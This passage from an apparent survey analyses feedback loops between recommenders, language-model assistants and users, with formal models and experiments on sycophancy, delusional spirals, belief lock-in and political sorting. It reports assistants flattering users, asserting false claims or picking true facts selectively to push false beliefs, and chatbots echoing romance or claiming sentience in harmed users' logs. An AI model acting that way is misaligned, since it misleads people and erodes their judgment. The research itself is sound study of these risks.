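In the model, the recommender keeps only the patterns in the table of ratings whose strength, measured by their singular values, is greater than α. Suppose 90 users rate a popular book 1 and a niche book 0, and 10 users do the reverse. The two singular values are √90 ≈ 9.5 and √10 ≈ 3.2. If α = 4, the recommender drops the weaker pattern, which held all its information about the 10 users' taste, and shows all 100 users the popular book.

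Now suppose that 20 of the 90 rate the niche book 0.8 to help the minority. The smaller singular value rises to about 4.4, so the system keeps both patterns. It recommends the niche book to the minority and still recommends the popular one to the helpers, who rate it higher. If the helpers rated the niche book 0.5, the value would reach only 3.7 and the minority would not get the book. If they rated it above 1, the system would start recommending it to them too.

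In this model, the campaign also benefits the platform, whether it values accuracy or engagement, because recommendations become more accurate and people interact more. The model includes no penalty for the helpers' effort.

Fedorova and colleagues also tested the idea on Goodreads reading records, using a small language model as the recommender. They altered the records so that 80% of the readers who mainly liked the 30 most popular books appeared to support ten niche books and their authors. This could significantly improve recommendations for the targeted niche readers, with little loss of overall accuracy. But a real campaign would rarely recruit such a large share of mainstream readers.

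Collective action depends on users being able to influence each other's recommendations, which Sharma and colleagues count as instability. Removing that influence would stop users from sabotaging a stranger's feed, but it would also stop the 20 helpers from doing anything for the minority. Auditors therefore can't treat stability as purely good without considering who uses the influence and for what.

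### Reachable but unlikely, or no longer wanted

Maximum reachability assumes that users choose the best possible ratings, which would require full knowledge of the model, as Curmei and colleagues point out. Carroll and colleagues cite research finding that people rarely use even simple controls, such as a "See less often" button. A low maximum is therefore strong evidence that the system restricts users, while a high one shows only that the system would let them reach an item. Dean and colleagues warn that an audit could make a system look fair when it isn't if the audit's measure of effort doesn't match how people behave. They add that recourse doesn't solve filter bubbles or toxic content.

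Reachability also does not measure changes in taste. Suppose a user likes comedy and drama equally and rates one film of each genre 0.71. Rating the drama slightly higher is enough to get another drama recommended first. If repeated comedies then shift the user's taste entirely to comedy, as the spherical model allows, honest ratings would be 1 for the comedy and 0 for the drama. The user would have to misreport both as about 0.5 for the recommender to score the two genres equally. The drama is still reachable, but the user no longer wants it. If the old ratings are still stored, even the difficulty measure for history edits stays the same, because it starts from those ratings and not from the user's current taste.

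## One user and a language-model assistant

An assistant, such as ChatGPT or Claude, is a language model that converses with a user and writes its own answers. The loop equations still apply, but their terms mean different things:

| Part of the loop | Recommender | Assistant |
|---|---|---|
| User state | What the person likes | What the person likes or believes |
| Content shown | An item from the catalogue | A reply written for this conversation |
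| User's behavior | Clicks, ratings, viewing time | The next message, and whether the person comes back |
| System's estimate | A fitted preference vector | The conversation so far and any stored notes about the user |
| Policy | A ranking rule | The trained network, which turns the conversation into a reply |

The network stays the same during a conversation, although companies may later retrain it on many users' feedback. The assistant still adapts because each reply depends on the earlier messages. Many assistants also keep a memory profile, a short summary of the user that carries over between conversations.

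### Which assumptions fail

The recommender models assume a catalogue of existing items, but an assistant isn't limited to one. Batista and Griffiths (2026) point out in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* that search engines filter existing content, while language models generate new content on demand.

The opinion models represent an article only by its stance, so the quality of its arguments doesn't affect how much it moves the reader. An assistant gives reasons that the user can weigh, so most models of assistants track beliefs instead of tastes.

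Users also make requests in words. They can state exactly what they want, which they can't do with a click, and they often reveal what they already think. Batista and Griffiths cite research on web searches in which people typed phrases such as "caffeine health risks" instead of "caffeine health effects" and got results that matched their wording.

### What more capable assistants would change

If the update rule reinforces what the user already thinks, a better model of the user should speed up the reinforcement. Suppose an assistant tries to echo the user's side of an issue and guesses that side correctly with probability q. In the opinion example with stances of 0 and 1, a user above 0.5 then gets replies with an average stance of q. A user at 0.6 with α = 0.1 moves by 0.01 on average in the first round if q = 0.7, and by 0.035 if q = 0.95. The opinion then hovers around q for as long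 as it stays above 0.5. Accuracy had the same effect in the simulations by Jiang and colleagues. If the user instead tires of agreement, a better model lets the assistant detect this sooner and change its replies.

Unlimited content makes any policy more effective, whether it aims to change a user's taste or preserve it, because it removes the limits that a catalogue sets. Under the spherical rule with η = 0.1, a catalogue that holds only a target at right angles to the user's taste can never move the user, because the affinity is zero. An assistant could write each piece at the angle that moves the user most, about 46° from their present taste, towards the target. Each piece then moves the user 2.7°, so 33 of them bring the user to the target. This uses only attraction to liked content, the better-supported part of the rule. An assistant could also write pieces that match the user's original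 taste exactly, which Dean and Morgenstern's recommender often couldn't find.

Written requests may widen reachability, because an assistant can write something that no recommender would rank first. But users benefit only if they ask. A user can get the best case against their own view in one message, but can get support for that view just as easily.

### A Bayesian user and a sycophantic assistant

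Sycophancy is an assistant's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the cost of accuracy. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, ask whether it could mislead someone who reasons perfectly. Their user is unsure about a yes-or-no fact, such as whether vaccines are safe. In the model they are safe. Each round has four steps:

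1. The user states a view, chosen at random according to her present belief. If she is 70% sure that vaccines are dangerous, she says so 70% of the time.
2. The assistant privately looks at two pieces of evidence. Each is reassuring with probability 3/5 and alarming with probability 2/5. If vaccines were dangerous, these probabilities would be reversed.
3. With probability π, the assistant makes whatever claim would most strengthen the view the user has just stated, true or not. Otherwise it reports one of the two pieces of evidence at random, truthfully.
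4. The user updates her belief by Bayes' rule, on the assumption that the assistant is impartial.

The sycophancy rate π is the share of replies chosen to please the user. A catastrophic delusional spiral occurs if the user becomes at least 99% confident in a false claim within 100 rounds.

Suppose the user begins undecided and says that she has doubts about the flu shot. The evidence is a study that finds no link between vaccines and autism, and a report of a severe allergic reaction. An impartial assistant mentions either one with equal probability. A sycophantic assistant mentions the allergic reaction, or falsely says that the study did find a link. After either alarming claim,

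P(dangerous) = (0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 0.6

In the next round she voices the false view with probability 60% instead of 50%, which makes another alarming claim more likely. Each alarming claim multiplies her odds by 1.5 and each reassuring one divides them by 1.5. She passes 99% once she has heard 12 more alarming claims than reassuring ones.

If b is her present belief that vaccines are dangerous, the probability that the next claim is alarming is

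πb + 0.4(1 − π)

At π = 0.5, this is above one half whenever b is above 0.6. A single alarming claim moves an undecided user to exactly 0.6, and after a second one the conversation tends to push her further from the truth. If π is below 1/6, there is no such threshold and the evidence tends to correct her at any value of b, though an unlucky run can still mislead her.

### Simulations, and why truthfulness isn't enough

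Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations at each of 11 values of π. Catastrophic spirals were very rare with an impartial assistant. They were significantly more common at π = 0.1, and their rate kept rising with π, reaching 0.5 at π = 1, where the assistant ignores the evidence. An assistant that invented claims at random also misled some users, but significantly fewer at every value of π above zero.

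At π = 1, the user ends up on the side of her first message about 74% of the time, by direct calculation. Chandra and colleagues say that the outcome depends on the first opinion she expresses, but that opinion only makes the matching outcome more likely.

They also tested an assistant that never says anything false but, when sycophantic, picks whichever of two true facts better supports the user's stated view. Only 40% of the facts are alarming, but a user who always voices the false view hears an alarming one in 64% of the sycophantic replies, because that is how often at least one of the two is alarming. Her only mistake is assuming that the assistant chose the fact at random.

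Without the limit of 100 rounds, we can calculate the share of users who eventually reach 99% confidence in the falsehood:

| Assistant | π = 0 | π = 0.5 | π = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can invent claims | 0.8% | 31% | 50% |
| Reports only true facts | 0.8% | 6% | 15% |

Chandra and colleagues cite tests that put the rate in leading models at 50% to 70%, as an order-of-magnitude estimate. The 31% in the table isn't a forecast for real people, because the simulated user has no source of information except the assistant and treats every claim as fresh, independent evidence. They also chose the strength of the evidence themselves.

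### A user who suspects sycophancy

An informed user knows that the assistant may be sycophantic and learns π along with the fact. If she knew that π was 0.5, an alarming reply to her doubts would multiply her odds by only 0.8/0.7, or about 1.14, instead of 1.5. She should still give the reply some weight, since some agreeable replies are honest. A long enough run of agreeable replies can still mislead her, especially before she has learned how sycophantic the assistant is.

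In the simulations, informed users had far fewer catastrophic spirals. Their rate was still significantly above the impartial baseline for π between 0.1 and 0.5, but it fell when π was 0.6 or higher because heavy sycophancy is easy to detect. With an assistant that reported only true facts, the rate was significantly above the baseline when π was 0.2 or higher. Informed users did worse with this assistant than with one that invented claims, probably because selected truths leave fewer signs of sycophancy.

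The effect that remains for informed users has to be small. If a Bayesian starts undecided and has the right model of her source, the probability that she ever becomes 99% sure of a falsehood is at most 1/99. The informed user initially treats all values of π as equally likely, so her rate of catastrophic spirals, averaged over those values, can't exceed about 1%. Chandra and colleagues stress that even a tiny rate matters when a billion people use assistants. Their result for informed users is best read as a concern about scale, since warning users removes most of the danger in this model.

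Real users may not discount a chatbot's sycophancy so well. According to Chandra and colleagues, Eugene Torres and Allan Brooks, whose delusions received wide press coverage, both came to suspect that their chatbots were sycophantic but kept spiraling into delusion.

### Examples drawn from the user's own hypothesis

The assistant in Batista and Griffiths' model doesn't look for the most persuasive claim. It produces examples that would be typical if the user's hypothesis were true. Suppose the user in the vaccine example is 60% sure of danger. She states that view 60% of the time, and the assistant then gives an alarming example with probability 0.6. The rest of the time she says that vaccines are safe, and it gives one with probability 0.4. Overall, the probability of an alarming example is

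0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52

An alarming example raises her belief to 0.69, and a reassuring one lowers it to 0.5. The average is 0.52 × 0.69 + 0.48 × 0.5 = 0.6, which is where she began. Batista and Griffiths prove that this holds in general. The examples come from the user's own expectations, so on average she learns nothing about the world from them. Yet each user becomes more and more certain, and in this example 60% would end up sure that vaccines are dangerous and 40% sure that they are safe, whatever the truth.

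They tested the idea on 557 people with a version of a classic puzzle. Participants saw the numbers 2-4-6 and tried to work out the rule behind them, which was simply that all the numbers are even. In each of three rounds they stated a hypothesis and their confidence in it, and between rounds an assistant built on GPT-5.1 gave them another sequence. The sequences depended on the condition:

| Sequences from the assistant | Found the rule | Change in confidence (0–100 scale) |
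|---|---|---|
| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| Chosen to contradict the hypothesis | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Chosen to fit the hypothesis | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No instructions on which to choose | 5.9% | +5.4 |

The assistant without special instructions therefore performed much like one told to confirm people's guesses. In a fifth condition, the assistant was told to be enthusiastic and make people feel intelligent, but not which sequences to choose, and 11.8% of people found the rule. The choice of examples may matter more than the flattery, although Batista and Griffiths don't report a test of that difference.

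The experiment gives qualified support to the sampling account. The comparison between random sequences and the default assistant was exploratory, and the planned comparison of discovery rates between confirming and contradicting sequences was not significant. About 16% of the people who saw random sequences never gave a final confidence rating, compared with 2% of those who saw confirming ones. Three rounds of a number puzzle also can't show whether certainty keeps growing over weeks.

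### Two stable beliefs

Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti (2026), in *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap*, describe the same danger with a differential equation. The state H is the log-odds of the false belief, which is zero for an undecided user and positive for one who leans toward the falsehood. For a user with no initial bias,

dH/dt = aH − 2r sinh H, where sinh H = (e^H − e^(−H))/2

The first term represents reinforcement by the assistant. Its strength a is the product of how much the assistant echoes the user and how much the user enjoys flattery. The second term pulls the user back toward indecision. If a is below 2r, every user ends up undecided. If a is above 2r, indecision becomes unstable and there are two stable states, one on each side of it.

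When r = 0.5, the threshold is a = 1. The user settles at 84% confidence in either the falsehood or the truth when a = 1.5, and at 90% when a = 2. Holding the user at the Bayesian model's 99% would require a to be about 10.8, because the pull back grows quickly with certainty.

Steady outside evidence subtracts a constant from dH/dt. If this constant exceeds a threshold, the false state disappears and the user moves to the true one and stays there even if the evidence stops. Increasing the reinforcement a from 1.5 to 2 nearly triples the threshold, from 0.33 to 0.90.

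When the conversation ends, the Bayesian user keeps her belief, while this user drifts back to indecision, much like the news-feed reader with a neutral anchor. The two models also treat awareness differently. Ghosh and colleagues represent an informed user by setting the response to flattery near zero, so their model assumes that awareness removes the problem.

In a follow-up, *Teacher Knows It Best* (Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti, 2026), users also influence one another, and a few well-connected "teachers" move steadily toward the truth whatever others think. In simulations, these teachers moved the whole network out of the false state. In the analysis, a few fast teachers can work better than many slow ones, but nothing limits how fast a teacher can change. *Teacher Knows It Best* also describes a model by Gallacher in which the assistant becomes more sycophantic when users are satisfied,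 which speeds up the spiral.

The Bayesian and two-state models rest on theory and simulation. Nobody has fitted either to records of how people's beliefs change, so we can't use the thresholds to determine which real assistants are safe.

### Whether knowing the user increases agreement

The effect of conversation history on the assistant's responses is easier to test than the rest of the loop, because it concerns only the assistant. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) had 38 American college students use a chatbot for everyday tasks for two weeks, sending an average of 90 messages each. The researchers then gave several models new requests for advice and political explanations, with and without the students' conversation histories.

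The models generally gave more agreeable advice when they had context. A memory profile raised agreement by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT 4.1 Mini, but made no significant difference for GPT 5.1. Knowledge of the user can't be the only cause, because Llama 4 Scout became 15% more agreeable after artificial conversations that contained nothing about the user.

The results for political mirroring fit the prediction about user models more closely. The students judged whether two of the models had inferred their political views correctly, and rated how well the explanations reflected those views. Context increased mirroring only when the inference was accurate, by roughly 0.25 to 0.5 points on a four-point scale. One model was at least somewhat accurate for 45% of the students and the other for 71%, so context may increase mirroring for more users as models improve.

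In MIT's article *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable*, Zewe quotes Jain's warning that heavy users may find themselves in an echo chamber they can't escape. The study doesn't test this, because it measured the assistants' replies but not changes in the students' views. Zewe also reports a suggestion to let users moderate personalization in long conversations, which would give them direct control over part of the loop.

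### Changes of belief

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) did measure people's judgments, in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*. In one experiment, 804 people imagined themselves in a dispute where most human judges thought they were in the wrong, then read an AI reply that either took their side or didn't. In another, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an AI model for eight rounds. Both used seven-point scales:

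| Effect of the sycophantic reply or model | Imagined dispute | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was right | +2.04 | +1.04 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.45 | −0.49 |

Every comparison was with a non-sycophantic AI, and no group made its judgments without AI. We therefore can't tell how much of the difference came from flattery making people more sure of themselves and how much came from the non-sycophantic AI making them less sure.

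In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave each of 1,510 participants ten of 30 decisions, such as how to invest money, how much to give a stranger or what to forecast for the stock market. Participants said which way they were leaning, then either decided at once or first talked for about three minutes with an assistant. The assistant was either an ordinary one or one instructed to be more sycophantic.

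The ordinary assistant was measurably sycophantic, since 62% of the considerations it raised supported the participant's leaning. Yet it brought people who leaned in opposite directions closer together. Their choices differed by 0.81 standard deviations after a conversation, compared with 1.03 without one. With the more sycophantic assistant, 77% of the considerations supported the participant's leaning, and the gap was almost unchanged. Of 249 experts surveyed, 82% had expected the ordinary assistant to push people apart.

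Conlon and Schwardmann think the assistant's information outweighed its slant. Accuracy on tasks with a correct answer improved by 0.12 standard deviations, and even a slanted list can contain a point someone had missed. The share of supporting considerations also predicted the effect on choices better than flattery did.

The two sets of experiments are compatible, because more sycophancy made people hold more firmly to their initial position in both. Conlon and Schwardmann's result also doesn't rule out the Bayesian model. At π = 0.5, an undecided user in that model tends to move toward the truth, even though 31% of these users eventually become sure of the falsehood. Three-minute conversations are enough to measure the average tendency, but detecting a rare spiral would take many longer conversations.

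Assistants can also move people away from their starting view. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, had AI systems argue for a fixed position on a British policy issue. The paper's four experiments involved 6,923 people. On a 100-point scale of agreement, AI moved people 8.2 points further than ordinary members of the public did, 5.9 further than professional canvassers and 4.6 further than elite debaters.

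The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. The debaters wrote 54 words per message and took about 95 seconds, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers limited the AI to human message length and speed, its claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and people could hardly tell which partners made things up. In this respect, they were more like the naive Bayesian user than the informed one.

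Of the people who initially opposed the assigned position, 48% supported it after talking to the AI. This is further evidence against the repulsion in the spherical rule, at least when an assistant can answer objections.

When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders from 7.3 to 0.4. Unlike in the experiment on X, exposure to the persuader had stopped, and opinions mostly returned to where they started. An anchor would produce this pattern, but so would forgetting or hearing the other side. With only two measurements after the conversation, we can't tell whether the effect faded within days or over months. If it takes months, people who talk to a persuasive assistant every week could accumulate a much larger change.

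### Changes of reliance

A user can come to depend on an assistant without changing their mind about anything else. In both experiments by Cheng and colleagues, participants rated the sycophantic replies about 9% higher in quality, trusted the sycophantic AI more and were more willing to use it again. If people act on such intentions, sycophancy leads them to have more conversations in which the belief loop can operate.

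By contrast, when Conlon and Schwardmann increased sycophancy beyond the usual level, participants found the assistant less useful and less enjoyable. There was also weak evidence that they were less willing to use it again, a choice that could affect a later conversation. People may like some validation but not unlimited amounts. They may also want it more when discussing a quarrel with a friend than when estimating a tax bill.

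*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analyzes 391,562 messages from the chat logs of 19 users who say they came to harm. Some relied on chatbots to an extreme degree, exchanging tens of thousands of messages within months. A language model labeled the messages, and the researchers checked a sample by hand. The paper gives two figures for the share of chatbot messages that showed signs of sycophancy, one above 70% and the other above 80%.

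After the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was more than twice as long on average. When a user expressed such interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to do so within its next three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply that it was sentient.

This resembles a reinforcing loop, but the direction of causation is unclear. People already attached to a chatbot probably talk longer and say more affectionate things. All 19 users were in the study because something had gone wrong, and it had no comparison group of heavy users who came to no harm. The logs therefore aren't enough to determine how common such spirals are, or whether these chatbots were more sycophantic than usual.

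### Changes of taste

None of these studies measured whether an assistant changes what people like. Cheng and colleagues found that people preferred sycophantic replies after a single exchange, which is more likely to reflect an existing taste for agreement than a new one. Hackenburg and colleagues measured behavior and found that people who had talked to the AI gave 21 pence more of a £1 bonus to charity than a control group, while people who had talked to professional canvassers gave 7 pence more. About four and a half months later, neither kind of conversation had a detectable effect on a new donation decision, so a lasting taste for giving seems unlikely.

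The evidence from recommenders doesn't settle whether a language-model assistant changes its user's tastes. It is unclear whether the mere-exposure effect applies to an assistant that varies its wording but keeps the same style or point of view. Researchers could test for a change in taste as they would with feeds, by assigning people to assistants that favor different kinds of fiction and later comparing which unlabeled stories they choose. To keep following the groups after the experiment ended, they would first have to clear the assistants' memory profiles, because these can keep the replies different.

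## Many users and a model trained on their feedback

The feedback loop between one user and an assistant runs within a conversation, or across several if the assistant keeps notes. Training adds a slower loop that connects many users. Companies collect their ratings and conversations, train the next version of the model partly on them, and release it to everyone. One person's reactions can therefore change the replies that other people get months later.

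A shared assistant can reduce differences between people that a personalized one would preserve. Suppose two users hold opinions of 0.2 and 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1, and each reply moves a user a tenth of the way toward its stance. An assistant that echoes each user leaves both where they are. An assistant trained on their average feedback takes a stance of 0.5 with both, so its first reply moves them to 0.23 and 0.77. After ten replies to each user, the gap has shrunk from 0.6 to 0.21. If the assistant instead takes a stance halfway between each user's current opinion and the average, the gap shrinks to 0.36.

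Real assistants seem to start from a common baseline and adjust somewhat to each user. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (Törnberg and Schimmel, 2026) reports that leading models typically score on the political left in standard questionnaires, but also adapt their answers to whoever seems to be asking. In every model analyzed in *Framing the Narrative* (2026), a user's stated ideology predicted the answers better than any other biographical detail.

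### How a shared belief gets stuck

Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) propose in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* that the training loop entrenches users' existing beliefs until a whole population shares one, possibly false, belief that new evidence can hardly change. In their formal model, N − 1 users and one assistant estimate an unknown number μ, and each takes a noisy measurement of it every round. Each user then combines their own measurements with the assistant's current belief, and the assistant combines its own measurements with the users' beliefs.

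A belief consists of an estimate and a precision, which measures how much evidence the holder claims to have. Suppose a user's four measurements average 10, and the assistant reports 13 with a precision equal to 20 measurements. If the user discounts the assistant's evidence to a tenth, it counts as two measurements:

new estimate = (4 × 10 + 2 × 13) / (4 + 2) = 11

Users mistakenly treat the assistant's evidence as independent of their own, when part of it came from them. The assistant makes the same mistake about its users' evidence.

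Let a be the assistant's trust in each user and b each user's trust in the assistant, where 1 means no discount. A measurement that a user passes on reaches the assistant with weight a, and the assistant then passes it to all N − 1 users with weight b. One round trip therefore multiplies its total weight among users by (N − 1)ab. Qiu and colleagues show that beliefs converge to the truth if this product is at most 1, and almost surely do not if

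(N − 1)ab > 1

With 100 users, trust levels just above 0.1 in both directions are enough to push the product above 1. If the product is 0.5, a measurement is counted again with less weight on each round trip, so all past measurements end up with about the same total weight and the group keeps learning. If both trust levels are 0.2, the product is 4, so old evidence quadruples in weight with every round trip while new evidence enters at its ordinary weight. The first two rounds of measurements then keep about 75% of the weight forever.

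(The published theorem refers to each agent's private estimate, which always converges to the truth because it averages independent measurements. The proof concerns the combined belief.)

"False" here means only "not exactly true". If the assistant measures as accurately as a user, the final error in the example with a product of 4 is, by direct calculation, typically less than a tenth of the error in a single measurement. The more serious problems are that claimed certainty grows without limit and that the group would barely respond if μ later changed. Averaging also wouldn't remove an error that most early users shared.

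Whether the condition gets easier to meet as the number of users grows depends on how the assistant learns. If developers average the feedback instead of adding it up, *a* falls in proportion to 1/(*N* − 1) and the number of users cancels out. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that people tend to discount individual opinions more in larger groups. They also argue that personalization would only replace one large echo chamber with many small ones. With a single user, however, the condition is *ab* > 1, so the user or the assistant has to trust the other's evidence more than its own.

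### Simulated groups

To test the idea in natural language, Qiu and colleagues had GPT-4.1-Nano play 100 people who held opinions from the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView. In every round, these agents consulted an "authority", played by the same model, which had summarized all their opinions. The researchers tried four topics, including population decline and the legacy of the American judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg.

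Opinions converged on all four questions, to around 0.1 or 0.9 on a scale between two extreme stances. On the Ginsburg question, opinions started in two clusters with an average near 0.5 and ended near 0.9. The formal model doesn't explain this shift, since weighted averaging would leave the group near 0.5. The shift may come from GPT-4.1-Nano's biases or from how it summarizes opinions. The agents also received no new evidence that could correct them, and their instructions described the authority as an expert.

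### Evidence from ChatGPT conversations

Qiu and colleagues then looked for early signs of lock-in in WildChat, a record of 837,989 conversations between 167,062 users and ChatGPT models over a year. They used language models to extract the concepts in people's messages and sorted them into a tree of clusters. Their main measure, lineage diversity, depends on the size of the smallest cluster that contains two randomly chosen concepts. It is 1 if the concepts are unrelated and 0 if they are identical. In a tree of a million concepts, it is 0.5 if their smallest shared cluster contains 1,000 concepts.

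The diversity of concepts related to morality, politics or religion fell over the year in GPT-4 conversations but rose in GPT-3.5 conversations. The trend turned significantly downward at all three model updates with enough data. We would expect this if each update feeds users' earlier views back to them.

A second analysis followed the most active 1% of users and controlled for time, language and other factors. The table gives the estimated effect of one update, divided by the standard deviation of the variation that the regression leaves unexplained:

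| Measure of diversity | Effect of one update | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Lineage diversity, value-related concepts | −0.12 | 0.07 |
| Lineage diversity, all concepts | −0.04 | 0.50 |
| Lineage diversity, all concepts, without templated messages | −0.04 | 0.35 |
| Depth diversity, value-related concepts | 0.00 | 0.98 |
| Topic entropy, value-related concepts | −0.14 | 0.035 |
| Difference between conversations, value-related concepts | −0.14 | 0.030 |

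The effects are small, and only two of the six are significant, neither of them for the main measure.

Diversity can also fall without lock-in. A new version may be better at certain tasks and attract more requests for them. Heavy users may settle on the few uses that work for them. Users may have moved work between GPT-4 and the cheaper GPT-3.5, although Qiu and colleagues doubt that this accounts for the large difference in value-related concepts. Other changes around the dates of the updates could also have affected the trend, and with only three updates, such coincidences are unlikely to average out.

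The measure also captures what people talk about rather than what they believe. Two users who argue opposite sides of the abortion debate mention mostly the same concepts. Qiu and colleagues call the evidence preliminary and recommend randomized experiments, which AI companies could run most easily.

### When users sort themselves among assistants

The lock-in model has only one assistant. Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues (2026), in *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback*, consider several that compete. User i has a fixed political position xᵢ between −1 (left) and 1 (right), and assistant m has a position z_m on the same scale. A user chooses among assistants by softmax, with

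utility of m = −α|xᵢ − z_m| + ρ if the user chose m last time

Here α measures sensitivity to political fit, and ρ represents habit and switching costs. Users give feedback that reflects their own position plus noise. Each assistant then updates:

new z = z + η(average feedback from its audience − z) − λz

The responsiveness η measures how strongly user feedback affects training, and λ pulls every assistant toward a common baseline at zero. Each assistant adapts to its own audience, much as creators do in the model where users and creators influence each other.

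Suppose half the users are at −0.4 and half at 0.4, and two assistants start at −0.05 and 0.05. We can use the paper's main settings (α = 4, η = 0.05, λ = 0.01, ρ = 0) and leave out the noise. A right-leaning user is 0.35 from the right-hand assistant and 0.45 from the other, and chooses the nearer one with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−4 × 0.1)) = 59.9%

The right-hand assistant's audience is therefore 59.9% right-leaning, with an average position of 0.079. Its position after training is

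0.05 + 0.05 × (0.079 − 0.05) − 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0509

The left-hand assistant moves to −0.0509. In the second round, the slightly larger difference sorts users slightly better, and the process repeats:

| | Start | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right-hand assistant's position | 0.0500 | 0.0509 | 0.0519 | 0.20 |
| Right-leaning users who choose it next | 59.9% | 60.1% | 60.2% | 83% |
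| Average position of its next audience | 0.079 | 0.080 | 0.082 | 0.26 |

The assistants' positions level off at about ±0.26. If both assistants had instead learned from all users' pooled feedback, which averages zero, their positions would have shrunk by 6% each round.

Törnberg and colleagues simulated 5,000 users and four assistants and found the same pattern. Assistants that started slightly to the left or right usually kept their left-to-right order as they moved apart. The separation largely disappeared when the researchers randomly reassigned feedback among users before training, so the separation depends on each assistant learning from its own audience.

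### Evidence for the two links

The sorting model assumes that users choose assistants by politics and that feedback changes the assistants. Evidence for the first assumption comes from a companion experiment in which 1,884 Americans judged answers from four AI systems and later chose one to use in a task that paid them for accuracy. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose Grok, and Democrats were more likely to choose Claude. The partisan gap in choices was 10.3 percentage points in the initial task and 19.9 points in the later, paid one. 71% of participants returned to a model they had preferred before. The fitted values of ρ imply a return rate of about 65% with neutral labels and 77% with brand names, so part of this loyalty is to the brand.

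For the second link, Törnberg and colleagues trained pairs of identical open models on artificial feedback based on survey answers. One copy learned from an audience of 90% Democrats and 10% Republicans, and the other from the reverse. They then asked both copies 160 new questions on which the parties differ strongly:

| Model | Questions answered differently |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 40.9% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 20.6% |
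| Mistral-7B | 12.1% |

In all five runs with each model, the average difference was in the expected political direction. But with gentler training, the Qwen and Mistral copies differed on only 3% to 4% of questions. Some of the disagreement is random, and the experiment had no pairs trained on the same kind of audience to measure how much.

Pooling feedback appeared to reduce disagreement between two copies of a smaller Qwen model. The copies disagreed on 31.9% of questions when each learned from its own audience, 16.9% when half the feedback came from the general population, and 3.8% when all of it did. The researchers ran each condition only once.

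Nobody has shown that people would notice the differences such training produces and switch assistants because of them. If they did, the two links would form a loop.

### What decides between convergence and divergence

The two models make different assumptions about who learns from whom:

| | One shared assistant | Competing assistants |
|---|---|---|
| Source of feedback | All users | Each assistant's own audience |
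| Users' views | Change | Stay fixed |
| Prediction | Users come to agree | Assistants move apart |
| Threshold | (N − 1)ab > 1 for a belief to get stuck | α × average \|x\| > 1 + λ/η for small differences to grow |

The second threshold follows from approximating the choice rule for assistants near the center, with ρ = 0. In the paper's simulated population, the average distance from the center is about 0.41, so at the main settings α must exceed roughly 2.9 for differences to grow. Törnberg and colleagues derive four estimates of α from the experiment, depending on the task and on how much people think the assistants differ: 1.03, 2.02, 2.07 and 4.03. Only the highest is above the threshold.

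Users' reluctance to switch assistants can change this result. They leave an assistant that doesn't suit them slightly more often than one that does, and if they otherwise stay put, this difference accumulates. With four assistants and a 71% repeat rate, this reluctance has about the same long-run effect as multiplying α by 1.6, which raises the two middle estimates above the threshold. The 1.6 may be too high, since some people return because of political fit, which α already includes. Extreme reluctance to switch would stop the process. If everyone in the two-assistant example kept their first choice forever, the assistants would move only from ±0.05 to about ±0.07.

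A stronger common baseline makes divergence less likely. Raising λ to 0.05 increases the threshold for α to about 4.9, above all four estimates. Companies may unintentionally create such a baseline by training on similar data. In tests reported in The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*, xAI's Grok 4.3 gave more right-leaning answers than any other model but still gave exclusively left-leaning ones more often. The article suggests that shared training data or training on rivals' outputs is a likely reason. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* found that chatbots other than Grok had not shifted much with politics in Washington, though newer conservative chatbots were beginning to divide the market.

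Differences between assistants aren't always political. According to *@Grok Is This True?*, fact-checks by Grok and Perplexity on the social network X agreed 52.6% of the time, but human fact-checkers agreed with each other only 64% of the time.

Giving user feedback more weight makes a shared belief more likely to get stuck in one model and competing assistants more likely to separate in the other. *Don't Let AI Choose Your Politics For You* recounts that OpenAI said it would rely less on short-term feedback after it withdrew an overly flattering update. That should reduce both risks. Pooling feedback across companies would keep assistants from separating but bring them closer to the single shared loop of the lock-in model. Törnberg and colleagues add that someone would have to decide whose preferences define the common target.

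People may also want less political matching than the sorting model assumes. *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) reports that both Republicans and Democrats perceived a left-leaning slant in AI answers, and that more users trusted a neutral stance.

Assistants could move apart while their users become more alike. University of Washington researchers found that both Democrats and Republicans moved toward the bias of the chatbot they talked with. In the two-assistant example, the right-hand assistant has reached only 0.20 after 100 rounds, so it would pull a user at 0.4 toward the center.

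### Language models inside recommenders

Companies also add language models to the older recommender loop, using them to describe users, generate extra training data or rank items. *Source Echo Chamber* (2024) found in simulations that recommenders can increasingly favor AI-generated content as clicks on it feed back into training. *EchoTrace* (Park, Lee and Lee, 2026), earlier titled *Echoes in the Loop*, studies recommenders that themselves depend on a language model.

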